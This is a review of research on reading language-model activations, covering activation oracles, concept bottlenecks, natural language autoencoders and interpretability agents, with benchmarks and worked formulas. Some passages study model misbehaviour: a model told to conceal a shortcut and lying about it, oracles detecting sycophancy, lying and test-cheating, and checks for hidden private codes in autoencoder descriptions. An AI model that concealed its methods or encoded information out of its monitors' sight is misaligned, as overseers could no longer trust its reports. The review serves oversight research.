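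The most effective change was to replace the LatentQA questions. Bauer and colleagues argue that activations often don't contain the answers to those questions, so training on them rewards guessing. To create new questions, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a passage of the target model's step-by-step reasoning. Sonnet split the passage in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, if the model is working through a geometry problem, the question might be which theorem it will use next. To learn to answer such questions, an oracle has to detect where the reasoning is going as well as what has been written so far.

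They also took the text for context prediction from the target model's own output instead of web pages, and read from later layers. A layer 62% of the way through the network worked better than one halfway through, and five neighbouring layers together worked better still. They also doubled the strength of the injection. In the example above, the formula becomes h′ = h + 2|h| · v/|v|, and the result is (3, 14) instead of (3, 9).

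To measure progress, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests. Some come from the earlier work, including the secret word test. Others ask the oracle to predict the answer a model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, to identify a number in a calculation, or to detect that the model is about to change its mind. One test targets text inversion. It takes vectors from identical words that follow different earlier text and checks whether the oracle's answers differ in a meaningful way, since an oracle that merely recovered the words would answer the same both times.

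On a scale adjusted for guessing, the original recipe scored 0.244. The new questions alone raised this to 0.310, and the target's own text alone raised it to 0.274. All four changes together raised it to 0.435. Most of the individual tests improved, so the higher average doesn't come from one outlier.

Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability "marginal". They think the new oracles are mainly more pleasant to use, because they follow instructions better and give more specific answers. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes the improvements on false and vague answers as "modest but significant". The researchers are cautious because oracles they trained for particular difficult tasks could match simple linear probes but never clearly beat them, and because in many settings a person could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

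AObench results, like those of any such test, also need careful interpretation. Language models grade many of the open-ended answers, and Bauer and colleagues say that these grades are noisy. Scoring yes-or-no questions by accuracy alone can also hide what an oracle has picked up. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle tended to answer "No" to everything and was right only 50% of the time. But it gave "Yes" a relatively higher score when the target model was sycophantic. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

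The number of vectors also matters. When asked why a model was about to change its mind, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's vector and 2.10 with vectors from the last 50 tokens. The second score is higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when reading the full text, but still low.

A more recent comparison is less favourable to oracles. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) tested a newer oracle for Qwen3.6-27B on five kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, lying and cheating on coding tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.796, which is well above chance, but a more capable model that read only the transcripts scored 0.828, and a version of Qwen trained to report on itself scored 0.907. The case for oracles is stronger when the text doesn't reveal the answer, as in the game of Taboo.

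Bauer and colleagues also tried to improve their oracles by rewarding good answers. Some scores rose and others fell. The main obstacle was that a language model acting as judge could not reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria. The researchers expect more data of the same kind to help, but they are more hopeful about natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into text and then try to rebuild the activation from that text. Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original provides a check on the description.

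## Compressing activations into concepts or text before answering

An Activation Oracle's answer gives no sign of whether it came from the activations, from the oracle's own inference or from a guess.

A concept layer lets users inspect values that the output depends on, but someone has to build the target model around it. The post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes putting the readable layer in the interface instead and leaving the target model unchanged. One part of the interface compresses the activations into a short, readable form, and another part answers from that alone. A user who doubts an answer can then inspect everything the second part received about the target.

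According to the post, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, rather than because they are the true units of a network. If so, anything else people can inspect could also serve as the bottleneck, including ordinary English. Researchers have tried both sparse features and English as bottlenecks.

### Sixteen concepts per token

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) describes a system that the research lab Transluce built for Llama 3.1 8B. An encoder compresses the model's activations into concepts, and a decoder answers questions from those concepts.

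The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each of them a direction in the space of activations. For every token, it scores how strongly the activation points in each direction, keeps the 16 highest scores, and sets the rest to zero. It then turns the remaining scores back into a vector:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b).

Here a is the activation from layer 15, W_enc and b produce the scores, TopK keeps the largest 16, and W_emb holds one learned vector per concept. If the dictionary had only four concepts and TopK kept two, the scores might be 3.1 for "law", 0.2 for "sport", −0.5 for "music" and 1.4 for "age". TopK would keep 3.1 and 1.4 and drop the other two, so a′ would be 3.1 times the vector for "law" plus 1.4 times the vector for "age".

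The decoder is a copy of Llama with a LoRA adapter. It receives the vectors a′ and a question in ordinary language, but not the original activations. The encoder does not receive the question. If it did, it could work out the answer and signal it with an arbitrary concept, such as "sport" for yes. Without the question, it has to pass on information that is useful for many different questions.

The encoder learns its concepts during training, so nobody has to choose them in advance. Huang and colleagues train the encoder and decoder on web text, cutting each passage into three stretches of 16 tokens. Llama processes the first two stretches, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third, one token at a time. This needs no labels because the passage contains the right continuation. The decoder therefore learns to predict the web text rather than Llama's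 output. When they trained the decoder to match Llama's predictions instead, the results were similar but slightly worse.

In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use. Adding a training term that nudges idle concepts towards current activations kept more than 90% of the concepts in use. An automated system then described each concept based on the texts on which it was most active.

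Fine-tuning then teaches the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as the user's marital status. The encoder stays fixed, so the concepts keep their meanings. The decoder is trained on conversations in which Llama's answers to several questions all fit the same assumption. The training labels therefore depend on Llama's behaviour, unlike the prepared answers in LatentQA.

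Huang and colleagues trained on 78 attributes and tested on two others, gender and age. When the decoder had also trained on at least 36 million tokens of web text, it was about as accurate as a LatentQA verbalizer that read the full activations, even though it read only the bottleneck's concepts. But the encoder and decoder had to be trained together. A decoder that read its concepts from a separately trained sparse autoencoder did poorly.

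The concepts are not always as readable as the design suggests. In one test conversation, the hidden system message identified the user as a woman, and the relevant concepts had descriptions that mentioned "her", "girl" and "she". In another, the user was male, and the relevant concepts were the token "Jeff" in names of people or places and the name "Luis". Few people would infer an assumption about gender from "Jeff" and "Luis" unless they already knew the decoder's answer.

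### Hidden hints and injected concepts

To test whether the decoder could reveal something the target would not report, the researchers asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th. Llama can't recall these, so the researchers put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut" and told Llama to pretend it had worked the number out. When asked afterwards whether it had used any shortcuts, Llama tended to describe a clever mathematical trick. The decoder, which received activations from the user's message, mentioned the hint far more often.

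However, the decoder did best when it received the full activations at test time, without the bottleneck. The LatentQA verbalizer, which never had a bottleneck, came a close second. So on this task, users could not trace the most revealing answers to a list of concepts. With 16 concepts per token, the decoder almost never succeeded until its training reached 72 million tokens. The hint was also in the prompt, where anyone could have read it.

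The experiment with injected concepts doesn't have that weakness. For each of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, the researchers built a steering vector and added it to Llama's activations while it processed the message "Hi," which gives no hint of the concept. They then asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. The decoder named the right one much more often than the LatentQA verbalizer, and more often than Llama itself when the researchers steered it and asked it directly. With more training, the 16-concept version of the decoder matched the version without a bottleneck.

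The dictionary performed worse than the decoder. At least one of the 16 concepts closest to an injected vector usually had a related description, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder found more concepts that were directly relevant. The decoder is a full language model and also receives the strength of each concept, so it can probably use information that the written descriptions leave out, much like leakage in a concept layer.

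On average, the decoder was also better than the LatentQA verbalizer or direct questioning at recognising that someone had tricked Llama into giving a harmful reply, though results varied widely and the bottleneck sometimes sharply reduced performance.

More training made the concepts easier to interpret, but the improvement levelled off between 72 and 144 million tokens. Sparse autoencoders that kept 50 features per token continued to improve and overtook the encoder. To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations, and these levelled off too. The researchers suspect that predictions are too easy a target, so the encoder soon has little left to learn from them.

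### Tracing an answer about refusals

The bottleneck should be most useful when the decoder gives a surprising answer. Llama refused 50 harmful requests and typically cited the user's safety. The researchers asked the decoder, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?" About half the time, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason for the refusal. The researchers then looked at the concepts and found that one, whose description mentions legal contexts and responsibility, was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases.

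Huang and colleagues call this independent evidence that legal concerns are present in Llama's activations, because a separate process wrote the concept descriptions. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the count of 48 out of 50, because the same description also covers full stops, formal contexts and references to future events, and the sample request in the paper ends with a full stop. They report no comparison with harmless requests, which might activate the concept just as often. The concept's presence also can't explain why the decoder mentioned liability in only half the cases. The question itself offers self-interest as one of two options, which invites that answer.

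A second case has better support. Llama often gets decimals wrong, such as answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work by Kevin Meng and colleagues had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which shows that the date information affects the answer. The refusal case has no comparable evidence. Still, outsiders can make these criticisms because they can inspect the concept list. An Activation Oracle that gave the same answer about liability would have provided no such list.

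### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A list of concepts cannot easily express how the concepts are related. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could mean that a dog bit a man or that a man bit a dog. A sentence can show which is meant, but training a model to describe activations in sentences requires some way to score the descriptions, and nobody knows what the correct description of an activation is.

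Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the company's method, explains that the method instead scores a description by how closely a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method, which uses three copies of the target model. The first stays unchanged and supplies activations, usually from about two thirds of the way through its layers. The second, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The third, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passages and outputs a vector.

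If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, the error is the squared distance between them, ‖h − ĥ‖², after scaling each activation to length 1. The researchers report the average error as the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − average error / variance.

The variance is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean, which is also the error of a reconstructor that returns the mean for every description. That reconstructor would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the variance is 0.50 and the average error is 0.20, the score is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.6.

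The measure compares vectors, not claims, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that 60% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

### How the two models learn

Training begins with a supervised stage, because an unmodified copy of the target produces nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a summary naming the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This stage alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

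The researchers admit that asking Claude to imagine what a model must be thinking about "leads the witness". They expect this to introduce biases, which they did not study carefully.

The second stage needs no summaries. The reconstructor continues to learn by ordinary regression, in which each step adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead, because it chooses whole words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with below-average error more likely and those with above-average error less likely. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, descriptions like the third become more likely and descriptions like the first less likely.

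The reward also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from the writing style it learned in the supervised stage. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further improvement takes much longer than the one before. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

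An auditor may not have to train new autoencoders for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on an original model still work on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in the fraction of variance explained.

Using an autoencoder also takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried describing the average of many neighbouring activations instead. This worked better than describing single activations for detecting that Qwen3-8B had made up a record, because the signal was present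 throughout the invented passage. It worked worse for finding the secret word in Taboo, where the descriptions mention the word mostly at the start of the model's reply.

### Testing for hidden codes

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the description is readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which, for example, starting with "The" means that the user is angry. The error would fall, but a person reading the description couldn't tell that the user was angry. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the text became garbled while the score went up.

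Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes keep the meaning, so if the information is in the meaning, the reconstructor should do nearly as well with the new wording. Each change lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training continued.

Rewriting the description to be coherent, which involved removing contradictory claims, also lowered the score substantially, as did cutting it to two or three sentences. The researchers attribute the drop to lost information, which seems right. But it also means that the reconstructor was getting something useful from contradictory claims, and it is hard to see how a human reader could do the same.

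Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test from outside the company on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The test measures the damage from rewriting a description as a share of the distance to the description of a different activation. The median damage was 2.1% when another model paraphrased the description and 15.2% when the same words were put in random order. Denamganaï concludes that any private convention is in the word order. However, scrambling a sentence also destroys much of its ordinary meaning, so the damage from scrambling would be well above zero even without a private convention.

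The outside model's paraphrases did slightly more damage than word changes drawn from the verbalizer's own alternatives. About 5% of the paraphrases lost more than a quarter of the distance, and a person can't tell which ones by reading them. The paraphrasing model was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may share tendencies with the autoencoder that a less closely related model would not.

The verbalizer could also score well without describing much by recovering the original text from the activation and quoting it. The reconstructor could then process that text much as the target did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some verbatim quotation, though the length limit prevents the verbalizer from quoting everything. Bazzani and Mossing built a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions shared a run of 11.2 tokens with the text on average, compared with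 2.8 for the standard design. They also trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

Even a description with no code and no copying could be wrong. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, a witness's description of "the tall dentist with the red car" might identify the right man even though he is an accountant.

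Denamganaï's other experiment supports them. For 40 conversations, the reconstructor was used to compare each activation with its own description and with descriptions of other activations. The activation's own description matched better in all 320 comparisons. Then a language model changed one claim in each description, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of a user's compliance question. The original matched better than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Changing one word hardly moves the rebuilt vector, so training barely penalizes a wrong word.

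Chalnev, who independently developed nearly the same method, describes a typical result in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. The verbalizer recovered that a female character was giving someone countable objects and filled in the other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the same pattern and recommend reading descriptions for their themes rather than relying on single claims.

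Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, and all their measures of usefulness improved during the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem, and worse at conveying when a passage of prose was written. The researchers suggest that these details do little to help rebuild the activation, so training replaces them with details that help more.

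They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones throughout training, which made the descriptions vague. For example, one text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary autoencoder wrongly placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The autoencoder trained with the added reward described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting", which has fewer errors but less detail. Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps made the claims more accurate with little increase in vagueness.

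Still, the descriptions can convey things that the target does not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. The same was true for bloggers' ages and the period in which books were written. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. The text therefore also contained the information, but Qwen could not put it into words when asked.

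### Descriptions without a question

An autoencoder's verbalizer receives no question. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), a post introducing a public demonstration of the method on Gemma and Llama models, describes the verbalizer's output as more a "raw" translation than an answer to a question. Users who want to know what the target model assumes about someone's nationality have to read the descriptions, which may not mention it.

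Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this an advantage. During testing, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the message plausibly suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They doubt anyone would have thought to ask the right question. They also argue that an unprompted statement is stronger evidence, because a verbalizer asked whether the user is Russian might agree just because the suggestion is plausible.

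To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an oracle answers yes to a direct question 90% of the time when the target represents the user as Russian, and 30% of the time when it doesn't, because the question suggests that answer. A yes is then three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose also that an unprompted description mentions Russian in 40% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. A mention is then 40 times as likely if the claim is true, so it is much stronger evidence than a yes.

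The comparison reverses for negative results. A "no" from the oracle is seven times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true (70% against 10%). A description that doesn't mention Russian is only 1.65 times as likely (99% against 60%), so it is weak evidence that the claim is false. On these numbers, descriptions are better than questions for discovering a problem but worse for ruling one out. Anthropic's own uses are mostly for discovery, such as looking for signs that a model recognises a test, or for the hidden goal in an auditing game.

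Even without a prompt, the verbalizer may mention certain topics whether or not the activation contains them, because it learned what to write about from Claude's summaries. If descriptions mentioned Russian for 10% of the users whom the target does not represent as Russian, a mention would be only four times as likely for users whom it does. The evidence in the Russian case is stronger than that, because the researchers checked five such conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

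Asking directly is far more convenient, but the wording of the question can determine the result. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gave an oracle activations from text in which the target had already stated its recommendation. The oracle answered correctly in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. The paper concludes that a failure to find something means little unless the same wording has succeeded in a case where the answer is known.

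If researchers know the question in advance and have labelled examples, a probe may work better than compressing activations into concepts or text. In Chalnev's comparison, probes were more accurate on all six classification tasks than a language model that read text descriptions of the activations. With only the last token's activation, the probe classified sentiment correctly 88.5% of the time and the language model 72.5%. The verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, loses some of the information. In a test on arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a probe read the first digit from the activation perfectly, but only 52% of the descriptions contained it.

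### Teaching an autoencoder to answer questions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to combine the two approaches. They took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four points in its training and fine-tuned each version on the LatentQA questions. If learning to describe activations teaches a general ability to read them, these versions should answer questions better than a verbalizer trained on the questions alone.

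All four did. But more reinforcement learning didn't reliably improve the answers, and the version that had completed only the supervised stage sometimes beat the later ones. The context-prediction training used for Activation Oracles takes less compute and often worked about as well. On one test, though, the models with the most of this training produced attempted reconstructions of the text instead of answering the question.

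Once the verbalizers could take questions, they had the same weaknesses as other oracles. Simple rewording changed their scores by up to 10% in either direction, and they gave confident answers that had no basis in the activations. They no longer had to write a description that the reconstructor could use, so nothing checked their answers against the activation. The researchers do not currently recommend this as a practical way to build an oracle, though they think training on questions and reconstruction together might work better.

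## Programs and agents that compute the answer

A user who doubts an Activation Oracle's answer can rerun only the oracle. Some researchers therefore limit the language model to translating the question into a command or choosing which tests to run. The answer then comes from recorded data or from an experiment on the target model.

The argument for this division is that language models are good at working out what people mean, but unreliable as a source of facts about another network's numbers. If a program counts the patients whose predicted diagnosis would change, the count doesn't depend on what the language model expected, and anyone with the command and the data can repeat it. Users also don't have to write the formulas that a formal query language requires. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) says this division makes it possible to use powerful language models for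 interpretability without trusting them.

### TalkToModel: from a question to a command

TalkToModel is an early system of this kind for models that classify rows of a table, such as patients or loan applicants. Slack, Krishna and colleagues built it because practitioners struggle to choose between explanation methods and interpret the results (*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, 2022).

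Suppose a nurse asks about a model that predicts diabetes, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" A fine-tuned language model turns this into the command

filter age greater than 35 and topk 3.

The first operation keeps only the patients over 35. The second ranks the features by their influence on the model's predictions for those patients and returns the top three. A fixed template then puts the result into a sentence. The language model does not write any of the reply, so it cannot add anything false.

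The command language has two dozen operations. While the language model writes a command, the system sets the probability of any ungrammatical token to zero, so every command will run, though it may not be the right one. Some operations handle follow-up questions by looking up earlier parts of the conversation. In one example, a user asks what the model predicts for patients over 30 and how those predictions would change if body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The system runs the model on the original rows and on altered copies, and the share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user then asks which two features matter more than BMI "for these people". The system reuses the age filter and names glucose and family history.

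The percentages are exact, but a feature's importance depends on how one measures it. TalkToModel computes several feature rankings with two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. It then makes small random changes to each ranking's top features and keeps the ranking for which the prediction changes most.

Slack and colleagues compared the system with a popular point-and-click dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant used each interface to answer five multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model.

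| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |

If unanswered questions are counted as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Of the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the machine-learning group. One participant in the machine-learning group would "almost always rather look at the data myself".

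These are large differences, but the study mostly measured how easily people could find a result. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient, whose answers took several steps to look up. The questions didn't cover whether to trust the model's prediction for a patient. The model was a set of decision trees rather than a neural network, though this matters less because TalkToModel uses only a model's inputs and outputs.

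### MAIA: an agent that runs experiments

TalkToModel can run only the operations its designers wrote, and none of them examines a model's internal state. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) instead describes MAIA, an agent in which a language model writes its own experiments. The language model is GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It receives a question about a vision model and a set of Python functions for testing that model.

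To find out what a neuron responds to, MAIA usually starts by retrieving, from a large collection, the 15 images that activate it most. If several of them show bow ties, it might propose that the neuron detects bow ties. It can then generate pictures of a bow tie on a child and on a pet, or edit a photograph to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt, and measure the neuron's activation each time. If the activation stays high without the bow tie, MAIA has to revise the hypothesis and test again.

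Rott Shaham and colleagues tried this on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. To score a description, they had GPT-4 use it to write prompts for images that should activate the neuron and images that should not, then measured the neuron's activations. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels a fixed set of images without running experiments, and often did as well as those of human experts using the same functions. The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour, for which human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%.

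Another test of MAIA measured classification accuracy rather than relying on anyone's judgement of a description. A network had learned to recognise dog breeds from images in which each breed usually appeared against the same kind of background. MAIA examined 50 of the network's neurons and chose 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. When the backgrounds changed, a classifier using only those 22 was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 70.5% for 22 neurons chosen at random.

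### Agents since MAIA

MAIA's design is still in use. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, which keeps most of MAIA's interface but can write code more freely and reuse the results of earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts, with an instruction to conclude after 25 rounds.

Other agents work on language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one that looks for sparse autoencoder features that mark a category of text, such as French or German, and then explains them. Barez and colleagues describe agents that choose among probes, sparse autoencoders and causal tests to answer a user's question, including when auditing a model for deception. They note that an agent can also work from prompts and outputs alone. Such an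 agent's conclusions may predict what the target model will do, but they don't explain the mechanism.

Explaining a circuit, a group of components that together perform one task, is harder than labelling a neuron. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called HyVE on 84 small transformers. Researchers had trained these transformers to follow short programs, so the correct explanations were known. In one transformer, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", an early MLP marks each "x" and a later attention component averages the marks.

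HyVE takes one component at a time. It records the component's activations, proposes a role for it, and writes down which result would support or refute the proposal. It then changes the component's activations and compares the effect with that prediction. After a refutation, it tries another hypothesis. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| Language model | Role category correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code ran without error |
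|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common of the five role categories would be right 44% of the time, so the scores for role category are less impressive than they look. The stronger models' hypotheses usually fitted their observations, and HyVE failed more often because a test was incomplete, the code broke, or it never settled on a hypothesis. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code produced errors. HyVE also worked fairly well on an addition circuit in an ordinary model, Llama 3 8B, where the version using Claude explained 8 of the 10 components correctly.

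### Manifestation Units: a database of components

Researchers should be able to look up what others have measured about a network's components, but these results usually stay in the files of one study. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a practitioner who asks about an image classifier, "which filters encode 'dog', and what happens if I amplify them?" (A filter is a unit that detects one pattern across an image.) The statistics needed to answer often exist, but the practitioner has no interface for querying them.

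Their protocol gives every component a record called a Manifestation Unit, which a program fills in automatically. It has six fields:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Entity (E) | The component's name, such as "Filter Conv2.15" |
| Semantics (S) | The concepts it is most strongly associated with, and how strongly |
| Relationships (R) | Other components whose activations rise or fall with it |
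| Dynamics (D) | Measurements such as its selectivity |
| Guidance (G) | How far to turn it up or down in an experiment |
| Attention (T) | In transformers, where an attention head looks and what it copies |

The attention part of a transformer layer consists of several such heads.

If a question names a component, the system finds its record by matching the name exactly, because searching by meaning cannot reliably find an arbitrary label such as "dimension 63". For a question such as "which filters detect dogs?", it searches by meaning over text generated from the other fields, except the measurements in D. Fixed templates turn the retrieved records into text, and a language model uses that text to write the reply. The system then checks any numbers in the reply against the stored ones. To amplify "dog", it selects only filters whose strongest association is "dog".

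Chouman and colleagues tested retrieval with 50 questions about the image classifier and 50 about a model that generates faces. Of the top five results, 96.8% were right for the classifier and 89.6% for the face model. With a search based mainly on keywords that had access to the same statistics, the figures were 20.4% and 18.0%. A program generated the questions, so results might be worse for questions people write themselves.

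They also tested whether the retrieved filters affect the classifier's decisions. Amplifying eight of them by a factor of 30 to 70 changed the prediction to the intended class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters, but amplification that strong pushes the network far outside its normal operation. Switching filters off on ordinary images is better evidence. On images that the network had classified correctly, switching off the retrieved filters reduced accuracy by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for random filters.

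The results for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, are weaker. GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and earlier research had identified seven attention heads that supply the name. Chouman and colleagues retrieved 30 of the model's 144 heads for each of eight wordings of the question. Using only the semantics and relationships fields, they found an average of 41% of the seven heads. Adding the other four fields lowered this to 19.6%, slightly below the roughly 21% expected from picking 30 heads at random.

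The researchers also copied activations between runs to measure how much of the effect the retrieved heads accounted for. The 30 heads restored 41% of it, compared with 23% for random heads, but no individual field significantly favoured heads with more causal influence. The researchers say their GPT-2 work contributes to retrieval rather than to showing what each head causes.

### HARP: searching a database of activations

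HARP, also from 2026, stores activations instead of facts about components. Balasubramanian and Feizi ran the language model Gemma 2 9B on about 3,900 documents and saved 26 million activation vectors, each with the surrounding text. When a user asks about a new activation, an agent based on GPT-4o mini searches this database and does simple arithmetic on the vectors. The agent never sees the text that produced the new activation.

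To list the concepts in an activation a, the agent retrieves the stored vectors most similar to it and reads the attached text. If many of the passages are about music, it averages the vectors from those passages and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction u for music. It then removes that direction from the activation:

a′ = a − (a · u)u.

For example, if a = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then a · u = 3 and a′ = (0, 4). The agent searches again with a′. If music no longer appears in the results, the agent keeps the concept and looks for the next one. Otherwise, it tries a better direction or removes several directions at once.

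To answer a question about a particular concept, the agent can build a probe without labelled data. To detect gender, for example, it writes 25 pairs of sentences such as "The doctor said she would call back" and "The doctor said he would call back". It runs the target model on them and subtracts the average activation for "he" from the average for "she". The user can then test the resulting direction on other examples.

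Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a large public sparse autoencoder and with the Activation Oracle that Karvonen and colleagues released for this model:

| Task | HARP | Activation Oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related texts only | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Finding the secret word in Taboo | 73% | 80% | 51% |
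| Finding the user's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The oracle's 80% is much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported for secret words. The newer test used a single vector from the start of the model's reply, where the oracle is known to do better, and counted related words as correct, such as "fire" for "flame".

HARP also did best at listing the main concepts in summaries of Congressional bills and in Wikipedia passages. Its directions steered the model better than the sparse autoencoder's did, but scored only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2.

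Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest treating an oracle or a sparse autoencoder as a "lossy database". Training compresses many examples into the tool, so adding a missing subject means retraining it. HARP did badly on the Congressional bills at first because its database contained few legal documents, and adding some fixed the problem. On secret words, HARP came within seven percentage points of the oracle with just one search, and the researchers infer that the oracle's success there is largely retrieval. More generally, they conclude that trained methods do not yet extract significant insights beyond what a search of their training data could recover.

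### What a defender of trained verbalizers can answer

The oracle did win on secret words, and the comparison was uneven in places. To detect a concept, HARP scored every token of a text and took the highest score, but the oracle received one average of all the tokens, which could hide a data format mentioned in only a few words. The test against closely related texts used only two to eight of them per concept. The experiments also read from a layer where the sparse autoencoder worked well, whereas Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles halfway through the network.

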